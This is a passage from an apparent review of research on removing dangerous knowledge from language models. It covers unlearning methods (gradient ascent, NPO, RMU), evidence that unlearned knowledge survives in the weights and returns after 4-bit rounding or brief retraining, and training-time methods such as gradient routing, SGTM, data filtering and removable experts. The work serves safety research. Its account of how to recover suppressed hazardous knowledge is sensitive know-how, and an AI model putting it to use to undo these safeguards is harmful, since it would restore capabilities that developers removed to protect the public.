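Part of the difficulty may be that a fact has no single location. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, asked models for the same fact in several wordings and identified the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to each answer. They then calculated how far the wordings agreed:

consistency = neurons that appear for more than one wording / all neurons that appear for any wording

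If three wordings of a fact use neurons 1 and 2, neurons 2 and 3, and neurons 4 and 5, only one of the five neurons appears more than once, so the consistency is 0.2. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts fell below the team's threshold with all three locating methods they tried, and these facts averaged a consistency of about 0.03. Even the facts above the threshold averaged less than 0.2.

When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact, their score for successful erasure was 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score on the others to 0.40, but it doubled the model's perplexity and did much more damage to unrelated facts. A compromise that favoured neurons active across wordings scored 0.30 and raised perplexity by only 9%.

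The model might store a separate copy of the fact for each wording, or many of these neurons might recognise the wording and pass the question to a shared store that the locating methods miss. Chen and colleagues favour the view that neurons are tied to questions rather than facts, and that attention selects which neurons to use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly describes information as spread redundantly over many components depending on the input, and warns that locating a component doesn't explain how it works.

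### Kinds of processing and subjects

These results might suggest that kinds of processing, such as arithmetic, are easier to separate than subjects, such as biology. Bair and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they ran the same search on both and got large, specific drops only for the kinds of processing. The results of the curvature edit are similar. On a set of harder exam questions, the model kept 68% of its score in maths, 74% in chemistry and 78% in business, but about 95% in biology and history and all of it in computer science. The losses seem to follow the amount of calculation the questions require more than their subject, although health, at 87%, fits this pattern less well.

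A skill can be easy to disable without being stored separately. Every calculation requires the model to fetch the numbers, so blocking that step disables all arithmetic. A subject such as virology is a large collection of facts, and any step required to recall all of them, such as reading the question, is required for other subjects too. Bair and colleagues also searched only attention heads. Feed-forward layers may hold more of the facts, so a similar search there might find subjects that this one missed.

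The curvature results also divide abilities differently. Arithmetic suffered along with remembered facts while logical reasoning survived, so the damage may have depended on how many other tasks use the same weights. In some networks, one subject can be removed with little effect on the rest. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned an image classifier to forget rockets, its accuracy fell from 93.9% to zero on rockets and only from 89.8% to 89.4% on everything else. But that classifier had been trained with "rocket" as one of its labels, whereas nothing in a language model's training labels a sentence as virology.

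The idea would be wrong if someone could remove a subject from an ordinary language model as cleanly as Bair and colleagues removed school maths. If the subject were virology, the model would have to fail at answering questions about it in its own words, however they were phrased, and lose no more than a point or two on the rest of biology. Retraining could also count against the idea. Suppose a model without its maths heads relearned arithmetic from a few examples, when a model that had never learned it would need far more. Switching off those heads would then have only blocked the skill, and the apparent separation between processing and subjects would be mostly a difference in how easily each can be interrupted.

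## Whether unlearned knowledge has left the weights

A model that stops answering questions about a subject may have lost the knowledge, or the knowledge may still be in its weights but no longer affect its answers. The difference matters most when outsiders can obtain the weights, because they may be able to restore knowledge that unlearning only blocked. Most unlearning methods retrain a model until its answers or internal activations change, which could happen whether the knowledge is removed or only blocked.

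### How unlearning methods work

Most methods minimise a sum of two losses:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse on the retain set or departs from the original model's predictions there. The constant α sets the balance between the two losses. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one that never trained on the forget set.

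*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common forget losses. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the text to be forgotten, and it has no built-in stopping point. When Zhang and colleagues used it without a retain loss, their models' scores fell to zero on the knowledge they wanted to keep as well as the knowledge they wanted to remove.

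Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, slows down as it succeeds. If r is the probability that the model now gives a passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, then:

NPO forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

strength of the push, relative to gradient ascent = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, and NPO's push is as strong as gradient ascent's. If β is 0.1 and every token in a 100-token passage has become half as likely, then r is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, r^β is about 0.001, and the push is about 0.2% of its original strength. By then, training on the passage barely changes the weights, whether or not they still hold it.

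Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the model's internal numbers instead of its answers. It minimises:

‖a(forget text) − c × u‖² + α × ‖a(retain text) − a₀(retain text)‖²

Here a is the list of numbers at one chosen layer, a₀ is the same list in the original model, u is a random direction of length 1, and c sets how far training pushes a in that direction. Suppose the list has two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10. Training then moves the list towards (6, 8) for every passage about viruses, whatever the passage says. Later layers can no longer distinguish one fact about viruses from another. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, by Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues, shows theoretically that this makes the model less confident about its next token.

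*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test of hazardous knowledge described earlier, also presented a forerunner of RMU. The method pushed the model's activations towards those of a "novice", which it found by comparing the activations when prompts called the model a novice or an expert in a subject. It changed the weights of only three layers, so whatever the other layers stored about the subject was still there.

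### Rounding as a test

Zhang and colleagues found that, across unlearning methods that included a retain loss, models kept an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. GPTQ and AWQ, which use calibration text, restored about as much knowledge as plain rounding.

The table shows some of their results for the Harry Potter novels. The scores measure word overlap with the correct text or answer. Each cell gives the score at full precision and then at 4 bits. "Retained knowledge" here means material from a fan-written wiki about the novels.

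| Model | Reciting the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping predictions close to the original's | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| NPO, keeping predictions close to the original's | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |
| Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
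| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |

Rounding normally lowers a model's scores, and it lowered the original model's. But it raised the unlearned models' scores on questions about knowledge they were meant to keep, bringing them within two points of the rounded original. Rounding seems to have undone the unlearning as a whole, including the harm unlearning did to other knowledge.

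Before rounding, the unlearned models also answered questions about the novels worse than a model that had never been trained on them. Such a low score can be a sign of suppressed knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a clearer case, in which only about 20% of the answers read from the middle and later layers of an unlearned model were right, although guessing would have scored 50%. Those layers must still have carried the information, because if each question had two possible answers, reversing the model's answers would have made about 80% of them right.

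### Following one weight

Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured how far unlearning moved the weights of a model with 7 billion weights. They used gradient ascent with a retain loss on the BBC news articles. About 83% of the weights didn't change at all, and the average change was about 0.00003, far smaller than their 4-bit rounding step of about 0.268.

If unlearning moves a weight from 0.30000 to 0.30003, both values round to 0.268 and the edit is lost. The edit would survive only if the weight were within 0.00003 of 0.402, where rounding switches to the next multiple of 0.268. For weights spread evenly between multiples, the chance of this is about 1 in 9,000. Mishra and Mehreen found that more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning.

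This can't be the whole explanation. An 8-bit step is 16 times smaller than a 4-bit step, but at about 0.017 it is still more than 500 times the average change, so rounding to 8 bits should also return nearly all the weights to their old values. But the models that Zhang and colleagues rounded to 8 bits showed about as little of the unlearned knowledge as they had before rounding.

The few weights that do switch may account for the difference. Each one moves by a whole quantisation step, far more than unlearning moved it. At 8 bits, about 16 times as many weights switch, and each moves one-sixteenth as far. The total change is about the same on average, but it is spread more evenly and so follows the original edit more closely.

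*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. It found that the forget loss changes sharply around the unlearned weights, so forgetting holds only in a small region. Any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding could push the model out of that region. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding errors could test this. If the knowledge returned, forgetting was fragile in general. Otherwise, rounding must have restored the knowledge by reversing the edit.

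### What recovery after rounding proves

Plain rounding uses only the model's weights, so it can't add knowledge of Harry Potter. If knowledge of the novels returns after rounding, the unlearned weights must still have contained it. The recovery also suggests that the unlearning edits were small compared with the rounding step, partly because developers use much lower learning rates for unlearning than for ordinary training.

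Quantisation can restore unlearned knowledge whether one weight stored it or many, so its return doesn't show that the knowledge was distributed. In the toy network from the first section, suppose a single weight of 100 stores a fact, and unlearning lowers it to 99. Rounding to the nearest 10 restores it. If a hundred weights of 1 store the fact instead, and unlearning lowers each to 0.99, rounding to the nearest 0.1 restores them all.

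### Methods that survive rounding

If the edits are too small, one remedy is to make them larger. Zhang and colleagues tried this by raising the learning rate only for the modules with the largest gradients on the forget set. With one version of NPO, the rounded model's score for reciting the novels fell from 66.0 to zero. But larger edits can also damage general knowledge. With one version of gradient ascent, the model's score on general trivia questions fell from 6.7 to zero even before rounding.

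Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, froze the original weights and trained a small number of added weights, which allowed a higher learning rate. They merged the added weights into the originals before rounding. In their best case on the novels, both forget scores stayed at or near zero after 4-bit rounding, and the model scored 50.3 on retained knowledge, about the same as the rounded original's 51.1. But zero is again probably lower than a model never trained on the novels would score.

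Abitante and colleagues' results also raise doubts about how general the original failure is. When they repeated the standard methods, most forget scores fell after rounding instead of rising. One version of NPO fell from 51.4 to 38.7 on reciting the novels. That model had not forgotten much before rounding, but a model trained with a version of gradient ascent scored zero before and after rounding while keeping most of its other knowledge. They still attribute the failure to small edits, though it hardly appears in their own table. The recovery probably depends a lot on the training settings.

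Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during unlearning, on the weights where they expect it to do the most harm, and update only a few layers. On the news articles, their version of gradient ascent scored 33.0 on forgotten knowledge after 4-bit rounding, compared with 50.9 for the standard version. A score of 33.0 is close to the 36.0 of Zhang and colleagues' retrained model, which had never seen the articles. But Wang and colleagues' version scored lower on retained knowledge, at 38.9 against 46.5 for the retrained model.

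In another reply from 2026, Mishra and Mehreen require the model's output scores on forgotten examples to move by at least half a rounding step. This threshold is only a rough guide, because changes in outputs and changes in weights are on different scales. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the edits in selected layers and counts how many edited weights change their rounded value. After unlearning with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding raised the model's score on forgotten news articles from about 19 to 29, still below the 35 of a rounded model that had never seen them.

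If a method passes this test, rounding the weights doesn't reverse its edits. The knowledge could still be in the weights, though, and further training might bring it back.

### Models that behave alike but relearn at different speeds

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that brief further training often reversed unlearning. In one model with 6 billion weights, 100 rounds of gradient ascent cut accuracy at predicting the forgotten text from 78.9% to 9.1%, and accuracy on the retained text from 65.5% to 6.2%. Further training raised them to 80.0% and 65.0%. In such cases, the model's internal representations had stayed largely intact even though its accuracy had fallen sharply. With a learning rate six times as high, accuracy on the forgotten text fell to zero, and further training raised it only to 2.1%. Accuracy on the retained text recovered only to 1.8%,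 so the model had also lost the knowledge it was meant to keep.

A fair relearning test needs a comparison with a model that never saw the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both English and Korean text until the two models nearly matched. They also trained a randomly initialised student to copy the same predictions.

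All three models now behaved almost the same. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean, the model that had once known the language learned it much faster than the others. The fresh student learned at about the same speed as the model that had never seen Korean. The result was similar when the models were trained to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

So even a perfect match in behaviour doesn't guarantee that the knowledge has gone. Something useful for Korean had survived in the bilingual model's weights. It may have been vocabulary and grammar, or a more general ability to process Korean characters. The experiment can't show which, and it doesn't show where in the network it was.

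### Distilling after unlearning

A developer doesn't normally have a model that never saw the dangerous material, so Lee and colleagues tested whether an ordinary unlearned model could serve as the teacher. They tried three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. In each case, a fresh student trained on the unlearned model's predictions learned only what was still present in them, and it was much harder to retrain than the unlearned model itself.

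Distilling an unlearned model into a student makes the unlearning resist retraining only if the teacher was unlearned well. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, the skills to be removed. The uncertainty method left 80% and 1.3%, and its student resisted retraining better.

Training a fresh student costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

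damaged weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random noise

The model is undamaged when α is 0 and a completely new network when α and β are both 1. In one of the main tests, α was 0.6 and β was 0.1, so a weight of 0.5 shrank to 0.2, plus a little noise. The damaged model then trained to copy the unlearned one until it recovered at least 95% of its performance on the retain set, or had gone through the training text once. This distillation rebuilds abilities that appear in the unlearned model's outputs, but does little to rebuild those that its outputs don't reveal.

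More damage made the model harder to retrain but took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO made the model as resistant to retraining as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computing power. For a large model, that is still an enormous amount of computing. UNDO saves more on labelling, since it needs labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. A developer who already plans to distil a model could add the unlearning step with little extra work.

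A student that keeps part of its teacher's weights may also keep some of the knowledge that the teacher retains but does not show in its outputs. In experiments on subliminal learning, traits passed much more easily between models that shared starting weights, so lightly damaging the copied weights may not be enough to prevent the transfer.

The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to a public model with 2 billion weights, shrinking every weight by a quarter and adding no noise. The model became harder to retrain on the biology and cybersecurity covered by WMDP, but its score on general exam questions was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

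Methods that need less compute may achieve some of the same effect. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) applied the same further training after each of 50 unlearning runs. Forgetting survived if it had happened before the retain loss rose by 0.1%, but later forgetting was usually reversible. A careful edit might therefore remove knowledge without training a fresh student. However, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that some knowledge could still be recovered after this method, and that models resisted retraining better if unlearning also changed the minor components of their internal representations. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), models recovered knowledge more slowly after a newer method than after its rivals, but their scores on hazardous knowledge still rose substantially with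 enough retraining.

### Planting knowledge in known weights

None of these tests can show whether a method changed the weights that store the knowledge, because nobody knows which weights those are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing in advance which weights would store it. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the email addresses, driver's licence numbers and other personal details of 1,200 invented people.

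The researchers divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out a few parts such as the last two layers. Training on text about a group could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change any weight. The researchers then used unlearning methods to try to remove details of people in three groups and keep those of people in the other three. The details to be removed therefore lay in about 15% of the eligible weights.

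Each weight was scored by how much, or in what direction, unlearning had changed it. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the true location scored higher than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Of several ways to score the changes, each method was judged by the one that favoured it most.

They tested three existing methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, AlphaEdit treats feed-forward layers as associative memories and edits them, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change. They compared these with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, which was allowed to change only the weights in the true location. The table gives the results for email addresses, with the 1-billion-weight model before the slash and the 7-billion-weight model after it.

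| Method | Precision | Forgotten details still predicted correctly (share of tokens) | Change in exam score (MMLU, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 / 0.500 | 63.2% / 37.1% | +0.1 / +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 / 0.500 | 36.8% / 1.6% | −1.5 / −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 / 0.512 | 17.7% / 9.8% | −1.8 / −28.8 |
| Gradient ascent, given the true location | 0.915 / 0.911 | 1.6% / 1.6% | −1.2 / −1.5 |

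No existing method scored above 0.516 across all the kinds of detail tested. In the larger model, MemFlex suppressed the email addresses as well as the method that was given the location, but it didn't change the right weights any more than the other existing methods did. The method given the location has high precision in the last row only because it could not change any other weights. The more important result is that such a simple method made the model forget so well, and did so little harm, once it had the location.

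Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the forgotten details came back after each model had some further training on other invented people. Many email addresses returned after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after gradient ascent in the true location. For phone numbers and licence numbers, though, SimNPO resisted recovery just as well as gradient ascent in the true location, despite its poor precision, so changing the right weights may help prevent recovery but isn't always necessary.

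Like the fact-editing described earlier, an unlearning method could suppress a fact without changing the weights that store it. Further training could then recover the fact.

### Whether planted knowledge resembles natural knowledge

The planted details may not behave like knowledge learned in ordinary training. When Boglioni and colleagues gave each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models failed to memorise the details to a useful degree. Even with 5%, they memorised fewer details than models that could use all their weights. A model without this limit would probably spread the same details more widely, and the researchers doubt that ordinary models always store memories so locally.

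The planted details are also unusually easy to separate from everything else. A licence number has little to do with any other fact, and the details to be forgotten were deliberately stored in different weights from those to be kept. The two sets covered different kinds of detail, because some methods had worked badly when both contained the same kind. Dangerous biology shares concepts, vocabulary and methods with harmless biology, and Wybitul and colleagues found that this kind of overlap makes removal more harmful. Knowing where a real model stores virology would probably help less than knowing where the planted details were.

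The test may also be unfair to existing methods because the planted weights are scattered at random, so a tool that works on whole modules can't pick them out. Natural knowledge may follow the model's structure more closely, in which case AlphaEdit and MemFlex could do better than chance. But the researchers measured both methods' precision within the modules each one edited and found no improvement. When they assigned whole neurons and attention heads to each group instead, the models memorised the details about equally well. Running the unlearning methods on those models would show how much of the failure was due to the scattering.

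A model may not store its knowledge where it is easy to remove, so Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine what the model learns from it to chosen weights from the start.

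## Training models so that dangerous knowledge can be removed

A developer who decides in advance where a model will store a subject doesn't have to search for it afterwards. That search often fails. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried existing unlearning and locating methods on public models with 67 million to 8 billion weights. No method did all three of the things needed, which were to remove a chosen ability, leave related skills intact and keep the ability from returning with further training. When they weakened a model's knowledge of the programming language Perl by gradually editing one layer, training on eight examples restored at least half of what the model had lost.

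Developers can instead leave the subject out of the training text, or let the model learn it only in weights they can later delete.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any piece of text can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restrict this with a mask, m, which depends on both the text and the weight. In simplified form:

change in weight = −learning rate × m × gradient

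If m is 1, training on the text changes the weight as usual, and if m is 0, it leaves the weight alone. The model still uses all its weights to make predictions, so the mask affects only which weights change during training.

To find out whether this makes knowledge easier to remove, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories. They wanted to remove what it learned from the stories about forests and trees, which made up 20% of the text. They added extra neurons to some layers and reduced how much chosen words in those stories could change the original neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

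When every forest story had a label, filtering those stories out before training gave the model that best resisted relearning. Gradient routing removed more than filtering when some labels were missing, but it also made the model worse at other stories, and this harm grew as the researchers routed more text.

They then tried to isolate virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text, so the model also needed them for general text. Brief retraining on web text reversed most of the damage. Even after further training on two biology papers, the loss remained 0.18 above its original value on biology, but only 0.03 above it on web text.

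### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM, which trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights. The developer reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer, then sorts the training text into three groups:

| Text | Reserved weights while the model makes its prediction | Weights that training changes |
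|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Off (set to zero) | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |

At the end, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The developer could give a copy that still has them to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

Unlike the earlier method, SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and then sets the unwanted ones to zero. The earlier method blocked gradients as they passed back through the model's activations, which distorted the gradients of other weights and still let some of the routed text change weights outside the reserved area.

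In each of 16 layers, Shilov and colleagues' main test reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. These parts have about 4 million incoming and outgoing weights, less than 2% of the model's 254 million. When the model reads about biology, these weights can use everything the other weights compute, including grammar and general vocabulary, so they don't hold a complete, independent model of biology.

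### Absorption

Labelling is never complete, so some text about the dangerous subject will be unlabelled, and training on it can change every weight. Even so, the model stores surprisingly little of what it learns from this text outside the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*.

Suppose a model's answer to a question about viruses is r + s, where r is a reserved weight and s is a shared one. Both start at zero, and the right answer is 1. Labelled text changes only r, while unlabelled text changes r and s equally. If the model trains on the labelled text first, r rises to 1 and the unlabelled text then changes neither weight. If labelled and unlabelled examples alternate in small steps, r grows twice as fast as s, and training ends with r at 2/3 and s at 1/3. Deleting r then removes two-thirds of the answer. If a filter removed the labelled examples before training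 instead, the model would still learn the whole answer from the unlabelled ones.

Cloud and colleagues propose that the same thing happens with features in larger networks. Labelled text would create useful features in the reserved weights, and these features would then help to predict related unlabelled text, leaving less error for the other weights to correct. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that dimension after training also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

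Shilov and colleagues found more direct evidence in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove. After training, they switched off all the masks and measured which weights text in each language would change. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced much larger changes in the reserved weights than in the others.

They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. In a model with 64 million weights, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144 million, or about 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for a filter. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

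Larger models leaked less, but the models tested ranged only from 8 million to 64 million weights. The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting weights can make a model give Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which raises its loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not in their leakage measurements.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

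For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained the 254-million-weight model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter left out articles a classifier labelled as biology. The strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, because articles on these subjects often contain some biology.

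At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology articles than either filtered model. On the neighbouring subjects, its final performance was between those of the two filtered models, so it had learned some medicine and chemistry from articles that the strict filter threw away. But it knew less biology than even the strictly filtered model, as we would expect if the reserved weights had absorbed the biology in those articles. SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%, which means it needed that much more computing power to reach the same performance. (Another estimate in the same paper is 5%.)

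The researchers then trained each model on a mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover | As a share of the biology in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 62% |
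| Strict filter | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 92 million | 67% |

The filtered models had seen little or no biology, so they serve as the control for the relearning test. The SGTM model relearned biology about as slowly as they did, so its weights can have retained little that was useful for the subject. The model treated with RMU recovered about seven times faster.

This doesn't show that SGTM lasts longer than filtering, because the SGTM model was slightly worse in general, which could have slowed its relearning. To test this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance. In the later stages, the two models relearned biology at about the same rate.

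### Whether separation makes unlearning less harmful

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to control how entangled biology was with other subjects. They trained six models of the same design on the same Wikipedia text, using SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training. They left the reserved weights in place and applied three unlearning methods, none of which used the location of those weights.

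They compared the models at the point where unlearning had raised the loss on biology by 0.4. A form of gradient ascent that focuses on the model's most confident predictions did about four times as much damage to other subjects in the ordinary model as in the most separated models. The ratio was about the same for RMU, though it did very little damage to any of the models. The third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values while training on the knowledge to be kept, did only about 1.3 times as much damage in the ordinary model, and the margins of error overlapped.

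The six models formed two groups, with little variation within each. Biology was much better separated in the models that used SGTM for at least 60% of training than in the others. Under RMU, however, the 20% model did about as well as the most separated models.

The experiment rules out differences in the text or the unlearning method, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed more than entanglement. In particular, it concentrates biology in a small set of weights, which a gradient-based unlearning method might find more easily. LACUNA, the experiment with planted personal details, showed how much knowing the location can help. Researchers could separate the effects of concentration and entanglement by comparing models that store biology in equally few weights but differ in how much structure biology shares with other subjects.

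### Leaving the subject out of the training text

Filtering is simpler than gradient routing, and developers have tested it on larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strict filter removed the 8 to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on potentially dangerous biology. In a milder version, a small classifier restored some of the harmless documents to the data for the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

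The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions when the test scored each answer separately instead of listing the options. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall noticeably. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training withstood.

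When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered ones learned no more hazardous biology. But the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal numbers when it processes dangerous text. The Wikipedia text is unlikely to have taught the model hazardous biology, so the knowledge was probably still in its weights.

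Even so, reversing the filter may not cost much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing power would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining the text is the bigger obstacle. The team that built the WMDP tests reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, which cover only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.

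Removing whole documents also removes their harmless parts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to stop models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. In one version, medical tokens stayed in the input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the notation used for gradient routing, this sets m to zero for every weight whenever the next token is medical. Gradient routing would let the model learn to predict that token, but only in the reserved weights.

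In another version, Rathi and Radford replaced medical tokens with a placeholder. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss on biology questions. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

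### Larger trials of removable weights

A developer who relies on filtering has to train a separate model for every combination of subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, avoid this by adding a small removable module for each subject to every feed-forward layer. They tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each of the four can be switched on or off, so one trained model can provide 16 combinations.

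Training on text about a subject always changes that subject's module. In the main test, on models with 800 million weights, it also changed the shared weights about half the time. Changing the shared weights helps the model learn the subject, but separates that knowledge less cleanly from the rest of the model. Even so, the results closely matched those of models trained separately on filtered data.

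Roland and colleagues measured a model's knowledge of a subject as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A score of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. It doesn't mean that the model has kept 60% of the facts, because much of the early improvement on any subject comes from learning general language. When half of the text had no label, the new method reduced the average score on removed subjects to 0.60, while filtering reduced it only to 0.85. Absorption could explain this advantage, but the researchers haven't confirmed that it does.

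They repeated the test, with full labels, on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Their method's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed subject widened as the models grew. This is much better evidence about scale than the leakage results, but it is also limited. The researchers trained only one model per method at 2 billion weights and above, and the largest model had an unusually high score on the subject it was meant to keep. Their relearning test used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than the 92 million that the SGTM model needed. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

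Researchers have since used gradient routing on larger models, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments on models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights, in which researchers froze a finished model and routed new learning into added weights. Deleting the added weights can remove a bad habit the model picked up during later training, but not the biology it had already learned.

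### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Most large models have already learned about dangerous subjects, so developers would like to move that knowledge without retraining from scratch. The Wikipedia experiment suggests this may be possible, since biology separated well even in a model that trained normally for the first 40% of its steps. However, *DETER* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford's filtering worked less well when they introduced it later in training.

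Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts in three already trained mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4. Ordinary experts don't divide neatly by subject, so the method, REX, creates new ones. In each layer, it copies the eight experts that hazardous text activates most relative to general text, then weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, while general text changes only the original experts, with the new ones switched off. The router also learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. The researchers then delete the new experts and suppress the remaining hazardous knowledge with a light round of RMU.

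They tested how well the removal lasted by training the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science sections left out. The table shows scores on the WMDP biology test, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
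| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU alone, then further training | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU, then further training | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| New experts put back for further training, then deleted again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

The last row gives the method's best results after further training, but it applies to a developer who does all the training before releasing the model. An outsider wouldn't have the new experts to put back. The row above is closer to the outsider's position. In that row, the Qwen model's score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, almost exactly its score before RMU, and the same happened with Intern-S2. In both models, further training seems to have undone the RMU step and left only the effect of deleting the experts. Since the training text avoided life science, most of the recovered knowledge was probably still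 in the weights. Someone who trained the model on dangerous biology might recover more.

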